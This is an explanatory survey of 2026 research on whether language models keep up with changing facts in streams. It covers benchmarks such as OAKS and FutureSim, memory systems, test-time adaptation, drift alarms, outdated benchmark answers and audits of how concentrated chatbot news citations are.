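Each StreamBench question has one right answer, tied to one date. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents OAKS, a benchmark in which the right answer to a question changes 4.7 times on average. A model receives a text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and answers the same questions after each chunk. Its score on a question is the share of chunks after which it answers correctly.

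OAKS has two parts. OAKS-BABI contains 1,224 questions about simple invented facts, such as who is holding an object. These facts are scattered through unrelated passages from novels. Some questions are about the latest fact, and others require counting or comparing. OAKS-Novel contains 870 multiple-choice questions about the plots of 39 novels. Paid readers who already knew the books marked the right answer for every chunk.

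The researchers tested 14 models. The table compares questions whose answers changed two or three times with those whose answers changed most often (at least six times in OAKS-BABI and five in OAKS-Novel).

| Model | BABI, all | BABI, few changes | BABI, many changes | Novel, all | Novel, few changes | Novel, many changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 70.3% | 55.6% | 75.5% | 80.3% | 73.0% |
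| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3% | 64.6% | 50.9% | 76.7% | 83.7% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.8% | 48.4% | 40.0% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 59.4% |
| Average, main comparison | 39.4% | 42.2% | 33.3% | 57.5% | 65.4% | 53.0% |

Frequent changes lowered accuracy in both parts. The higher scores on novels don't show that stories are easier to follow, since random guessing would get 18.6% of those questions right and the models may remember some of the books from training.

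Accuracy also fell as the text got longer, and more steeply in OAKS-BABI. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the evidence for an answer there usually appears only once, while important facts often recur in a novel. If they are right, a model would be more likely to lose track of an event with a single news report than one that many outlets repeat. But the two parts differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not vary the number of mentions directly.

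Retrieval had little effect on average. The models received the 30 chunks that a search program ranked as most relevant, instead of the whole text so far. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 60.3% to 62.2% on OAKS-BABI, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 66.3% to 51.3%. A search can easily miss text needed to answer a question. For example, counting how often a character has moved requires every mention of a move. That doesn't explain why retrieval affected two similar models so differently, and each result comes from a single run.

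Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on OAKS-BABI from 42.9% to 60.3% and Qwen3-30B's from 35.8% to 43.6%. On novels, it slightly lowered the scores of both models that Kim and colleagues compared. They think it helps most when a question requires tracking several explicit facts at once.

### Changing an answer too often or too rarely

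Two models can get the same score even if one over-updates, changing its answer when nothing relevant has happened, and the other under-updates, keeping its answer after the facts have changed.

Kim and colleagues give an example from *Around the World in Eighty Days*, where the question is how Phileas Fogg is travelling. In the simplified version below, the models' answers are invented, and a cross marks a wrong answer.

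| Chunk | Right answer | Over-updating model | Under-updating model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steamer | Steamer | Steamer |
| 2 | Steamer | Train ✗ | Steamer |
| 3 | Train | Train | Steamer ✗ |
| 4 | Train | Steamer ✗ | Steamer ✗ |
| 5 | Elephant | Elephant | Steamer ✗ |
| 6 | Elephant | Train ✗ | Steamer ✗ |
| 7 | Elephant | Elephant | Elephant |
| 8 | Elephant | Steamer ✗ | Elephant |

Both models are right half of the time. The over-updating model responds to every change but does not keep the correct answer. The under-updating model never responds to the train journey and responds to the elephant two chunks late. Both would get full marks on a single test after chunk 7.

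To separate these mistakes, Kim and colleagues divide the time between changes into phases and sort every wrong answer into one of three kinds:

- A late answer comes before the model's first right answer in a phase.
- A distracted answer comes after the model has already been right in that phase.
- A missed answer belongs to a phase in which the model is never right.

In the example, all of the over-updating model's errors are distracted answers. The under-updating model has two missed answers and two late ones. The next table gives the results on OAKS-BABI.

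| Model | Missed | Distracted | Late | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 7.0% | 31.8% | 5.1% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no extended reasoning | 22.3% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 43.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.1% | 38.8% | 8.6% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.3% | 26.5% | 5.4% | 37.8% |

Gemma and GPT-OSS have almost the same accuracy, but Gemma misses twice as many changes and GPT-OSS is distracted more often. Extended reasoning made Gemini miss far fewer changes but did not help it keep a correct answer.

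The right answer stayed the same at 94% of the steps in OAKS-BABI. At those steps, the models in this analysis switched to a wrong answer, or from one wrong answer to another, 32% of the time on average. Most new chunks contain nothing that should change a model's answer, so telling it to pay more attention to new information could make it worse.

Models over-update in other settings too. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models evidence piece by piece and compared their probability estimates with the mathematically correct ones. In a coin task, larger models sometimes moved towards certainty when the evidence supported only a moderate change.

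*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak et al., 2026) tested newer models on real news, replayed day by day from late December 2025 to late March 2026. AI agents could search the news published so far and revise their forecasts on 330 questions. The best, GPT 5.5, reached 25% accuracy. This figure can't be compared with the OAKS scores, because the agents had to predict events that no article had yet reported. The replay also revealed under-updating. GLM 5.1 revised its forecasts least often and performed poorly, while DeepSeek V4 Pro revised nearly all of its forecasts and improved substantially from a weak start.

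### Memory systems on streams

A stream eventually exceeds any context window, so a system that follows one for months has to store some of what it reads and discard the rest. The agents in FutureSim kept notes, and Goel and colleagues saw the agents treat their own earlier explanations and lessons as facts, which led to overconfident mistakes.

Kim and colleagues tested three memory systems on OAKS-BABI, all with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The model scored 24.7% when it read as much of the text as fitted in its context window and 32.4% with ordinary retrieval. MemAgent, which rewrites its notes after every chunk, scored 31.3%, A-Mem 30.3% and HippoRAG2 20.8%. On the questions with the most changes, MemAgent scored slightly higher than retrieval, 29.1% against 27.5%.

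A stronger model doesn't remove the problem. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 78 questions about personal facts that changed over several conversations, such as where a friend lives. The model answered 92% correctly when it could see all the relevant conversations, but 77% when it could keep only 300 characters of notes, which it rewrote after each conversation.

A limit of 300 characters is severe, so Patel also tried a larger one with GPT-4.1-mini on 25 questions. Lengthening the history from about two conversations to 48 cut accuracy from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit to about 7,150 characters left accuracy at 28%, as four wrong answers became right and four right answers became wrong. With so few questions, the test could have missed a moderate benefit, but it suggests that extra space alone won't restore what the model loses. Patel works for Vrin, a company that develops memory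 for AI systems.

The memory in *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) stores every version of a fact it receives. For example, it might hold "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later date, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A search for Sagan's current team matches both statements about equally well. Murshed tested three ways of dealing with this on 468 facts that had really changed. The last column shows the results when later statements shortened the name, for example to "Sagan".

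| Method | Current version ranked first | Both versions in the top five | Current version first, shortened names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity | 46.4% | 97.4% | 11.1% |
| Search, then put the newest of the top results first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 73.7% |
| Overwrite the old version if the full name matches | 97.2% | 0% | 16.9% |

Sorting by date is a less complete solution than it appears, because the outdated version usually stays in the results. Its presence can matter more than which version comes first. Murshed compared two methods that put the same statement first for every question and differed only in what came after it. When the statements had no dates, final-answer accuracy differed between the methods by 29.5 points for one language model and 65.6 for another. This agrees with the controlled tests in which one outdated passage more than tripled the rate of wrong answers.

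Overwriting avoids the problem as long as the system recognises that two statements concern the same fact. Exact name matching fails when writers shorten names, as journalists usually do after the first mention. A program that accepts approximate matches put the current version first for 71.4% of the facts with shortened names. Keeping all the old versions and also using the program to interpret the question raised this to 83.1%.

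On a skewed stream, overwriting would help by reducing fifty articles with an old death toll to a single entry, which one newer article could replace. But it would also keep the latest report whether or not it was right. If a careless outlet published last, its figure would erase a better one, and the system would have no record of the disagreement.

### How much these tests reveal about skew

StreamBench's articles come from news archives, which cover some events more than others, but its limit of ten articles per event removes most of that difference. In the study of global disaster coverage by Cai and colleagues, the median event had 13 English articles and the most covered had 2,405. Under StreamBench's limit, each would have ten. Lee and colleagues also don't report accuracy separately for events with little coverage, so an average of 95% could include poor results on those events.

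Their choice of events adds another skew. They took the events from Wikipedia and, for the three recent stories, searched only for articles in English. A fire missing from Wikipedia's account of the Californian wildfires can't appear in the test, so a model isn't penalized for ignoring it.

OAKS tests updating and doesn't measure how well a model handles unrepresentative data. A novel has no competing outlets or neglected regions, and its text always contains the information needed to answer the questions. A perfect score would show that a model can follow the text it is given. A model needs that ability to read a stream, but it could still be misled if the stream left out half of the floods.

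Neither benchmark varies place or source systematically. To do so, researchers would have to replay the same weeks of news several times, change the share of articles from one region each time, and ask the same questions about that region. FutureSim could support such an experiment because it runs on a stored archive of 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources and lets users replace the articles and questions. So far, Goel and colleagues have used one archive for all agents and taken every question from Al Jazeera.

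Other 2026 benchmarks cover parts of the gap. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) tests searches for recent news but deliberately leaves out questions whose answers change, with plans to add them later. *StreamMemBench* (2026) tests six memory systems with newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on a week of recordings from the daily lives of six people, too few to represent a wider population.

*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 644 customs documents from Bangladesh, a type of source that most benchmarks don't use. The documents date from 1969 to 2025 and mix Bangla and English. Later documents amend earlier ones, so a model must work out which version was in force on a given date. The best of nine recent models averaged 68.5% across the tasks. When the prompt contained a misleading statement of the wrong version, the best accuracy was 26.7%. The study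 has no comparable set of documents from a better-documented country, so its results can't show how much of the difficulty is specific to Bangladesh.

### Tests that compare places

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a stream that varies by place. On each of 14 days in mid-February 2026, the researchers wrote questions from that day's articles on six regional BBC services and put them to six chatbots that could search the web. Accuracy was 79% on the Hindi questions and 89% to 91% on those from the other five services.

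The gap seems to come mainly from search. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but for Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details. Across all languages, failures to find the right source caused more than 70% of the errors. A better method of tracking changes would not have prevented these errors, because the article with the answer never reached the model.

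But each service had its own questions, so the Hindi questions may have been harder, or the BBC's Hindi articles harder to find. The chatbots answered each question only once, so the test can't show whether their answers would have changed after a later correction. All the questions came from one well-indexed publisher, and the chatbots would probably do worse on questions from a small local newspaper.

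*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) finds that language models forecast conflict less well in countries whose conflicts receive little news coverage. Gaps in the models' training data are a more likely cause than a lack of information in those countries' conflict records. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the same records, leaving out which country each record came from. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.400 in the under-covered countries and 0.402 overall, so the records contained about as much usable information there as elsewhere. The records could still omit many attacks in those countries, and the statistical model's score would not reveal it, because the researchers used the same records to check its forecasts.

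## Tests of adaptation, drift alarms and model choice on dated data

Researchers can test a method on a past stream by replaying the data in date order and letting the method use only what was available at each point. The benchmarks above use replay to test how well a fixed model follows the news. Replay can also test three decisions developers face while a system is in use: whether to let the model adapt, when to raise an alarm and which model to choose.

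A replay can easily reveal information too early. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a program that corrects numerical forecasts, such as forecasts of electricity use, by learning from their errors. Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps. When the replay revealed all 96 true values at once, the corrections improved the forecasts in 12 of 15 comparisons. When the values arrived only after the 96 steps had passed, as they would in real use, the corrections made the forecasts worse in all 15.

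### Adapting to questions without answers

Test-time adaptation updates a model during use from unlabelled inputs. A service receives many questions but rarely learns the right answers, so the model needs something else to learn from. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, use the wording of the questions. Their method, TLM, trains the model to predict that wording better:

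1. The model answers a batch of questions.
2. The method calculates the perplexity P(x) of each question x, which is high when the model predicts the question's own words badly.
3. It skips questions with a perplexity of about 20 or less. The others get a weight of 0.1 × P(x)/20, so a question with a perplexity of 40 has a weight of 0.2.
4. It adjusts a small set of added weights to lower the weighted perplexity, leaving the original weights alone.

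Better prediction of questions can improve answers because the same weights produce both. For a small update of size η, the change in the log-probability of the right answer y is approximately:

η × [∇ log P(x)] · [∇ log P(y given x)]

In this formula, P(x) is the probability of the question, not its perplexity. Each bracket is a gradient, the direction to move the weights to make the question or the answer more likely. If the two directions broadly agree, the product is positive and learning the question helps with the answer. Hu and colleagues found a positive product in 98.75% of 400 batches of questions with known answers.

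The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap with reference answers. In the offline test, the model could learn from the whole set of questions before answering any. In the online test, it answered questions as they arrived and updated after every 100.

| Subject | No adaptation | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 24.5 | 32.1 | 27.9 |
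| Agriculture | 8.3 | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| Medicine | 12.7 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
| Finance | 23.3 | 32.4 | 24.6 |

The online results are the better guide to performance on a stream, and the gains in medicine and finance almost disappeared in the online test. The paper's headline claim of at least a 20% improvement comes from the offline test.

A model can also raise its word overlap by picking up a dataset's style, without becoming more accurate. The medical data came from ChatGPT, for instance, so a model could score better by sounding more like ChatGPT. Style matters less in mathematics, where an answer must match exactly. Offline adaptation raised Llama 3's accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K from 76.1% to 80.7%.

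How well adaptation works depends heavily on the objective. Tent, an older method developed for images, makes a model more confident in its own predictions, and it lowered Llama 3's offline geography score from 24.5 to 7.8.

### When the stream arrives in runs

Hu and colleagues divided their data by subject, not by date, and kept each test within one dataset. They did not test what happens when a stream supplies data from one group for a long time and then returns to another.

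Suppose a storm hits region A and the next 500 flood reports all come from there. A model that updates after every 100 reports will make up to five updates without any reports from region B. Each update makes the model better at predicting A's place names and phrasing, but may make it worse at predicting B's when reports from there resume, because the model uses the same weights for both regions.

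TLM's rule for skipping questions offers some protection, because as A's reports become more predictable, more of them fall below the threshold and stop changing the model. In the online test, the rule cut the number of training steps from 5,000 to 1,514. If a few of B's reports arrive too, their unfamiliar wording may make them count more in training, but so would garbled text. Changing only a small set of added weights also limits forgetting. Hu and colleagues checked this on school mathematics but not on a second group of users, where LENS found that fine-tuned models did badly.

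The clearest evidence that runs of related inputs can do harm comes from images. In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Tent to adapt an image classifier to photographs with 15 kinds of distortion, such as blur, and varied how strongly neighbouring images in the stream were related. The table also gives the alignment, which is positive when steps that lower the unlabelled objective tend to lower the true error too.

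| Relation between neighbouring images | Alignment | Change in accuracy | Distortions with improved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | +14.66 points | 15 of 15 |
| Weak | 0.157 | +13.65 points | 15 of 15 |
| Strong | 0.090 | +3.61 points | 12 of 15 |
| Very strong | −0.028 | −12.65 points | 0 of 15 |

The same method on the same kind of images went from a large gain to a large loss when only the order changed. Language models may respond differently, especially with TLM's objective, but a test on shuffled questions doesn't show that adaptation is safe on a stream with long runs of similar inputs.

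### How long recovery takes

Zhou and colleagues also worked out how long a model needs to recover after the stream changes. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of batches is:

τ ≈ C / (B α² ε)

- B is the number of examples in a batch.
- α is the alignment.
- ε is the extra error that the developer will accept.
- C is 1 if the examples are independent and rises as they become more closely related.

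Because α is squared, a poorly aligned objective greatly slows recovery. In a simple simulation, doubling the alignment from 0.05 to 0.10 cut the recovery time from 322 batches to 77. Increasing the batch size from 4 to 16 cut it from 82 to 19.

A batch of B related examples, such as fifty articles about the same flood, acts like a smaller batch of B/C independent ones. In the theory, C = 1 + 4√d/(1 − √d), where d measures how slowly the relation between batches fades. If d is 0.25, C is 5, and a batch of 100 reports is equivalent to 20 independent ones.

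Zhou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no method limited to this kind of unlabelled signal can recover much faster. If the objective is also biased, some error may remain however long the model adapts. Recovery also takes up more of the stream when changes are frequent. If a stream of 10,000 batches changes 19 times, and the model needs 100 batches to recover at the start and after each change, it could spend 2,000 batches, or 20% of the stream, recovering.

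The theory assumes that the loss is smooth near the starting weights, and the experiments used a one-variable simulation and images. The theory also defines recovery by performance on whatever the stream now contains. If the stream shifts towards region A, a model recovers by becoming suited to A, so faster adaptation could make a skewed stream more harmful.

### Using the order of the stream

Runs can also help a model, because neighbouring items often have the same answer. In *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026) keep the model's weights fixed and learn how often one answer follows another. Their method, OATTA, multiplies the model's probability for each answer by the probability predicted from the previous answers, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

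Suppose a classifier gives a 45% chance that a flood damaged homes. The previous reports were about damage, and the method has learned that another damage report follows 80% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 for damage and 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 for no damage, so the chance of damage rises to 0.36/0.47, or 77%. This helps if the new report is about the same storm. If it is about an unrelated flood in region B, the earlier reports from region A can push the classifier towards the wrong answer.

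OATTA improved accuracy in 72 of 75 comparisons on animal photographs, body-sensor readings and tweets. On the tweets, the only language data, three small BERT models went through each user's posts in date order and classified them as positive or negative. OATTA raised their accuracy by 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points, to between 86% and 87%. The researchers tested on the users with the longest histories, so the gain may be smaller for people who seldom post.

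OATTA has an optional fallback for streams whose order carries no information. The fallback checks whether the learned order has recently predicted the model's outputs better than the overall frequency of each answer, and relies more on the original model if it hasn't. On randomly ordered images, OATTA lowered accuracy by 3.92 points without the fallback and by 0.15 with it. The fallback also reduced the accuracy gain where order was informative, from 12.23 points to 6.35 when each image had a 98% chance of belonging to the same class as the one before.

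The fallback compares predictions with the model's own outputs rather than with the right answers. If the model makes the same mistake on every report from a village, the mistakes form a predictable sequence, and the fallback may treat the order of the reports as useful. In a test on badly distorted images, OATTA tended to help only when the original model was right at least 48.2% of the time.

### Alarms that bet on a change

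A developer can monitor a stream for drift and decide how to respond to each alarm, instead of having the model adapt automatically. Over thousands of checks, something will eventually look unusual by chance, so the alarm needs a rule that limits false alarms. One approach treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, a different team from the one behind the recovery theory, start with a reference set of items from before any change. Before each new item arrives, the monitor chooses a feature f that it expects to have become more common. It then updates a running total M:

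M(new) = (1 + M(old)) × (1 + λr)

The return r is the value of f for the new item minus the average of f over the reference set. The number λ sets the size of the bet, and each step adds a new stake of 1.

Suppose 6 of 30 reference reports mention power cuts, so the average is 0.2, and λ is 0.5. A new report that mentions power cuts has a return of 0.8, which multiplies the stake by 1.4. A report that doesn't mention them has a return of −0.2, which multiplies the stake by 0.9. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 100.

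| New report | Mentions power cuts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.7 |
| 3 | No | 3.3 |
| 4 | No | 3.9 |
| 5 | Yes | 6.8 |
| 6 | Yes | 10.9 |
| 8 | Yes | 24.8 |
| 10 | Yes | 52.0 |
| 12 | Yes | 105.2 |

Reports 5 to 12 all mention power cuts, and the alarm sounds at report 12. If nothing had changed, the average multiplier would be 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the total would grow on average only by the stake of 1 added at each step. A threshold of 100 therefore gives an average of at least 100 reports before a false alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

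The monitor can change its feature as it learns, provided each feature is chosen before the next item arrives and without using the reference set. Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the feature. One trains a classifier on embeddings to separate earlier items from later ones. The other has a language model suggest yes-or-no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

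They tested the monitors on three collections:

- Restaurant reviews, in which the share mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%.
- Bird photographs, in which the share showing yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%. In a separate test, white crowns rose from 30% to 95%.
- Clinical notes drafted by an AI system at a San Francisco hospital, with the doctors' edits, from 60 days before and after a known model update.

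Monitors that learned what to look for usually detected the change sooner than those with a fixed measure, at the same intended false-alarm rate. The yes-or-no questions worked especially well on the reviews and photographs, where one nameable feature had changed. On the clinical notes, embeddings did better because the update had altered the whole structure of the drafts. The questions still helped the hospital's staff understand the change, for example by showing that doctors needed to remove irrelevant material less often.

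The false-alarm guarantee strictly holds only as the reference set becomes very large, but 30 items were enough in these tests. The guarantee also requires the items to be independent. The researchers sampled the review and photograph streams from pools, whereas a real storm produces many similar articles in a row.

### When a model monitors its own adaptation

Han and colleagues show that such an alarm can fail badly when its items are not independent. They used their forecast-correcting program's errors both to update the program and to run a betting alarm. The alarm should have had at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, or about 3 runs in 60, but that guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the error scores is equally likely.

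Overlapping forecasts violate this condition. A forecast made at step 1 covers steps 2 to 97, and the next covers steps 3 to 98, so they share 95 of their 96 values. One odd value affects 96 scores in a row, and the alarm counts it as evidence each time.

In a simulation without any harmful change, the alarm crossed its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh values, and in 58 or 59 when the forecasts shared values. Scoring only every 96th forecast removed the overlap and restored the false-alarm guarantee in the simplest case, where the scoring rule was fixed and correct. For a program that was still learning, it reduced false alarms but gave no guarantee.

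Even without adaptation, the forecasting models' errors set off the alarm in all 45 runs on real data when the researchers fixed the scale of those errors in advance. The models forecast quantities such as weather and traffic, not text, but the same fault could easily arise in a monitor that scored a seven-day window of news every day, because each window would also share six days of articles with the one before.

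Adaptation can also prevent an alarm from detecting a real change. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change, an alarm monitoring the unadapted models detected it within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs. The same alarm detected nothing in 45 runs when it monitored the adapted forecasts, because the program had already adjusted to the change. Keeping an unadapted copy of a model for monitoring would keep such changes detectable, but it would require running two models.

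Responding to an alarm can also do damage. On the weather data, resetting part of the program after an alarm made its errors grow out of control with two of the three forecasting models. This happened when the replay revealed true values too early, and was much rarer with realistic delays.

### Alarms based on a model's confidence

Some monitors track a model's confidence, because it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Bansal and Gangwani (2025), in *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models*, applied this to three small sentiment classifiers, using 9,874 tweets about COVID-19 and 2,405 Reddit posts about the 2020 US election, all labeled for sentiment.

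During the pandemic, accuracy fell by as much as 23.4% and confidence by up to 13.1%. During election week, accuracy fell by up to 15.6% and confidence by up to 7.7%. The researchers report that their measures detected every event, while four methods based on comparing texts detected between 25% and 75% of them.

This is weak evidence for the alarm. The largest fall in any period is a poor guide to a typical one, and the study's overall effect sizes were small. Bansal and Gangwani don't report how often the alarm sounded when nothing was wrong, and a monitor that always sounded would also detect every event. The tweets are also said to run from January to June 2020 and to cover more than 390 days, which can't both be true.

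Low confidence also can't flag errors that a model makes confidently. If a phrase that used to be a compliment becomes sarcastic, the model may keep labelling it positive with no loss of confidence.

### Why an alarm misses a skew present from the start

A drift alarm normally compares the stream with its own past. If 27 of the 30 reference reports come from region A, and 90% of new reports also come from A, the average return on any bet about region is zero. The alarm will then go off only by chance, even though half of the floods happen in B.

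The alarm could even sound when the stream improves. If newspapers began to cover both regions equally, B's share of the reports would jump from 10% to 50%, and bets on B would win. A developer who responded by restoring the old mix would bring back the skew.

A reference based on the target population, such as river-gauge counts for each region, would let the monitor test for skew as well as drift, but it would not show what reports of the unreported floods would have said.

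### Choosing a model from its past scores

A developer choosing between several models wants to know which will do best next year. Developers usually rely on a benchmark score that averages results on questions from many years. Thomas and colleagues, whose measurements of web crawls showed steady drift, tested whether more recent scores predict future performance better.

The study covered 19 models with public weights, counting versions with and without extended reasoning as separate models. The 12 dated datasets cover tasks such as answering biomedical questions, classifying patents and matching court cases to citations. A forecasting method predicted the score for each year or month using only the scores on earlier questions. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

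| Forecast | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Exponential smoothing is an average that gives recent scores more weight. Chronos-2 is a general model for forecasting sequences of numbers.

Using the latest score instead of the historical average to forecast future scores cut the error by 35.1% for yearly forecasts and 19.8% for monthly ones. The average lags when scores keep rising or falling. If a model scores 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68% in successive years, the average is 64%, but the next score is more likely to be near 70%. Whether scores rise or fall depends on the task. Scores for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rose over time on questions about news but fell on predicting scientific citations.

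The improvement was larger on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows over time, where using the latest monthly score cut the average error from 15.5 points to 8.5.

Better forecasts often led to better choices. Thomas and colleagues counted how often each method picked a model that scored more than two points below the best available. For yearly choices, choosing by the latest score or by Chronos-2's forecasts roughly halved the rate of such mistakes. The historical average did worst in a test on classifying scientific papers, where it chose Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 years, although Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning was the best model in 10 of them.

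For monthly choices, however, selecting models by their latest score gave worse results than selecting them by their historical average, even though the latest score forecast their scores more accurately. Much of its advantage came from predicting months that were hard or easy for every model, which doesn't help rank them. Once Thomas and colleagues removed this shared error, the latest score's advantage fell from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23.3% and improved monthly choices. Monthly scores are probably too noisy to use alone, because a model that is usually two points behind can easily score higher in a single month.

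These replays put the questions in date order, but the models were all recent. A model scored on questions from 2014 may have read the answers during training, whereas a model in use faces questions from after its training. The researchers checked this on LiveCodeBench by using only problems from after each model's training cutoff, for both the forecasts and the scores they were based on. Using the latest score still cut the error by 39.0%.

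A good forecast also predicts performance on next year's version of the same collection, not on the target population. If the collection is skewed the same way every year, even a perfect forecast won't reveal poor accuracy on the groups the collection underrepresents.

### Benchmarks whose answers have aged

A score can also mislead if concept drift has made the benchmark's own answers out of date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so the correct answer, India, counts as wrong.

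In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in five popular benchmarks. They selected questions whose answers can change, searched the web for the current answers and, in July 2025, compared them with the benchmarks' official answers.

| Benchmark | Released | Outdated answers among time-sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% |
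| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% |

Age alone doesn't explain the differences, since BoolQ and Natural Questions came out in the same year. The percentages exclude questions with stable answers, so they don't mean that 64% of BoolQ is wrong.

Jiang and colleagues then tested eight models and counted how often a benchmark marked a correct, current answer as wrong. This happened on 7.6% to 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and benchmark. A model with newer knowledge could therefore rank below one that repeats outdated facts.

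The exact rates are uncertain because the current answers came from an automatic search. The search's answers matched the evidence it had found in 89.5% of 105 manually checked cases. GPT-4o-mini extracted answers for the search, and Qwen2.5-14B helped decide when to search further. Both were also among the eight models tested, and they had some of the highest rates of answers that the old benchmarks marked wrong even though they matched the search. Jiang and colleagues suggest that old benchmarks penalize newer models more, but a model's answers may also match those of a search it helped run, even when the search is wrong.

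BoolQ adds a further problem because each question comes with a passage that may be outdated. Without the passage, answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 matched current facts more often than they matched the official answers, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passage, they matched current facts less often than the official answers, by 12.2 points. The old passages drew the model towards old answers, which the benchmark scored as correct.

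## Audits of AI systems in use

An audit examines a system that people already use and that answers from whatever sources it finds on the live web. Outside researchers usually can't see the system's search results or weights, so they collect questions and study its answers and citations. Unlike most of the tests on dated data, audits of citations usually have no known right answers to compare against, so they can show which sources a system relies on but not whether its answers are right.

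### Measuring concentration

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent. Suppose three news sites receive 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's news traffic:

HHI = 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

The HHI is close to 0 when many small sites share the traffic and 10,000 when one site has all of it. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the equivalent number of equal-sized sites, about 2.6 here.

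If an AI system gives the same three sites 70%, 20% and 10% of its citations, the HHI of the citations is 5,400, which is 1.42 times the traffic's HHI of 3,800. If it gives them 20%, 30% and 50%, the two HHIs are equal, although the least visited site is the most cited. Equal HHIs therefore don't show that a system cites sites in proportion to their traffic.

### News citations in 77 countries

In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) used Wikipedia and Wikidata to identify the owners of 9,761 news sites. They combined these records with SimilarWeb's traffic estimates to measure concentration in 77 countries, then compared it with the citations made by seven AI systems.

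The table covers the five systems in the main comparison. Each ratio is the HHI of a system's citations divided by the HHI of traffic, and the figures are medians across countries.

| System | Ratio by outlet | Countries where citations are more concentrated, by outlet | Ratio by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 65 of 76 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 59 of 76 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 60 of 76 | 1.34 |
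| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 61 of 76 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 51 of 76 | 1.11 |

The ratios by owner may be lower because a system can cite an owner's main newspaper and ignore its smaller ones, which concentrates citations by outlet but not by owner. The comparison by owner also covers only 54 countries because many cited sites have no recorded owner.

The systems shared preferences that popularity doesn't explain. The most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The typical correlation between a system's ranking of outlets and their ranking by traffic was 0.51. If traffic were all that two systems had in common, their rankings would correlate at about 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26, but they correlated at 0.65. Someone who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may therefore get less independent evidence than they expect.

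The ratio of citation concentration to traffic concentration was higher in countries where traffic was less concentrated, with a correlation of −0.32. This is partly arithmetic, because the HHI can't exceed 10,000. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1.67 in a country with a traffic HHI of 6,000, but it could reach 10 in one with a traffic HHI of 1,000. Errors in the traffic estimates would also make the correlation more negative, because underestimating a country's traffic HHI makes its ratio too high.

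Carragher and Carley also estimated that US concentration by owner would rise by 33.3% if all visits from ordinary web search went through Google AI Overviews and followed its citations. They estimated a 9.9% rise from Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which brought CBS News and CNN under one owner in October 2026. The 33.3% figure assumes that readers follow the citations, but they click on only about one in twenty.

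### Where the counts come from

The citation counts come from Ahrefs, a company that sells data on how visible websites are in search engines and chatbots. Every month, Ahrefs asks the AI systems questions from Google's "People Also Ask" boxes and its own database of search terms. It describes the results as potential visibility, not actual audience reach, so the data may include citations that no user ever saw.

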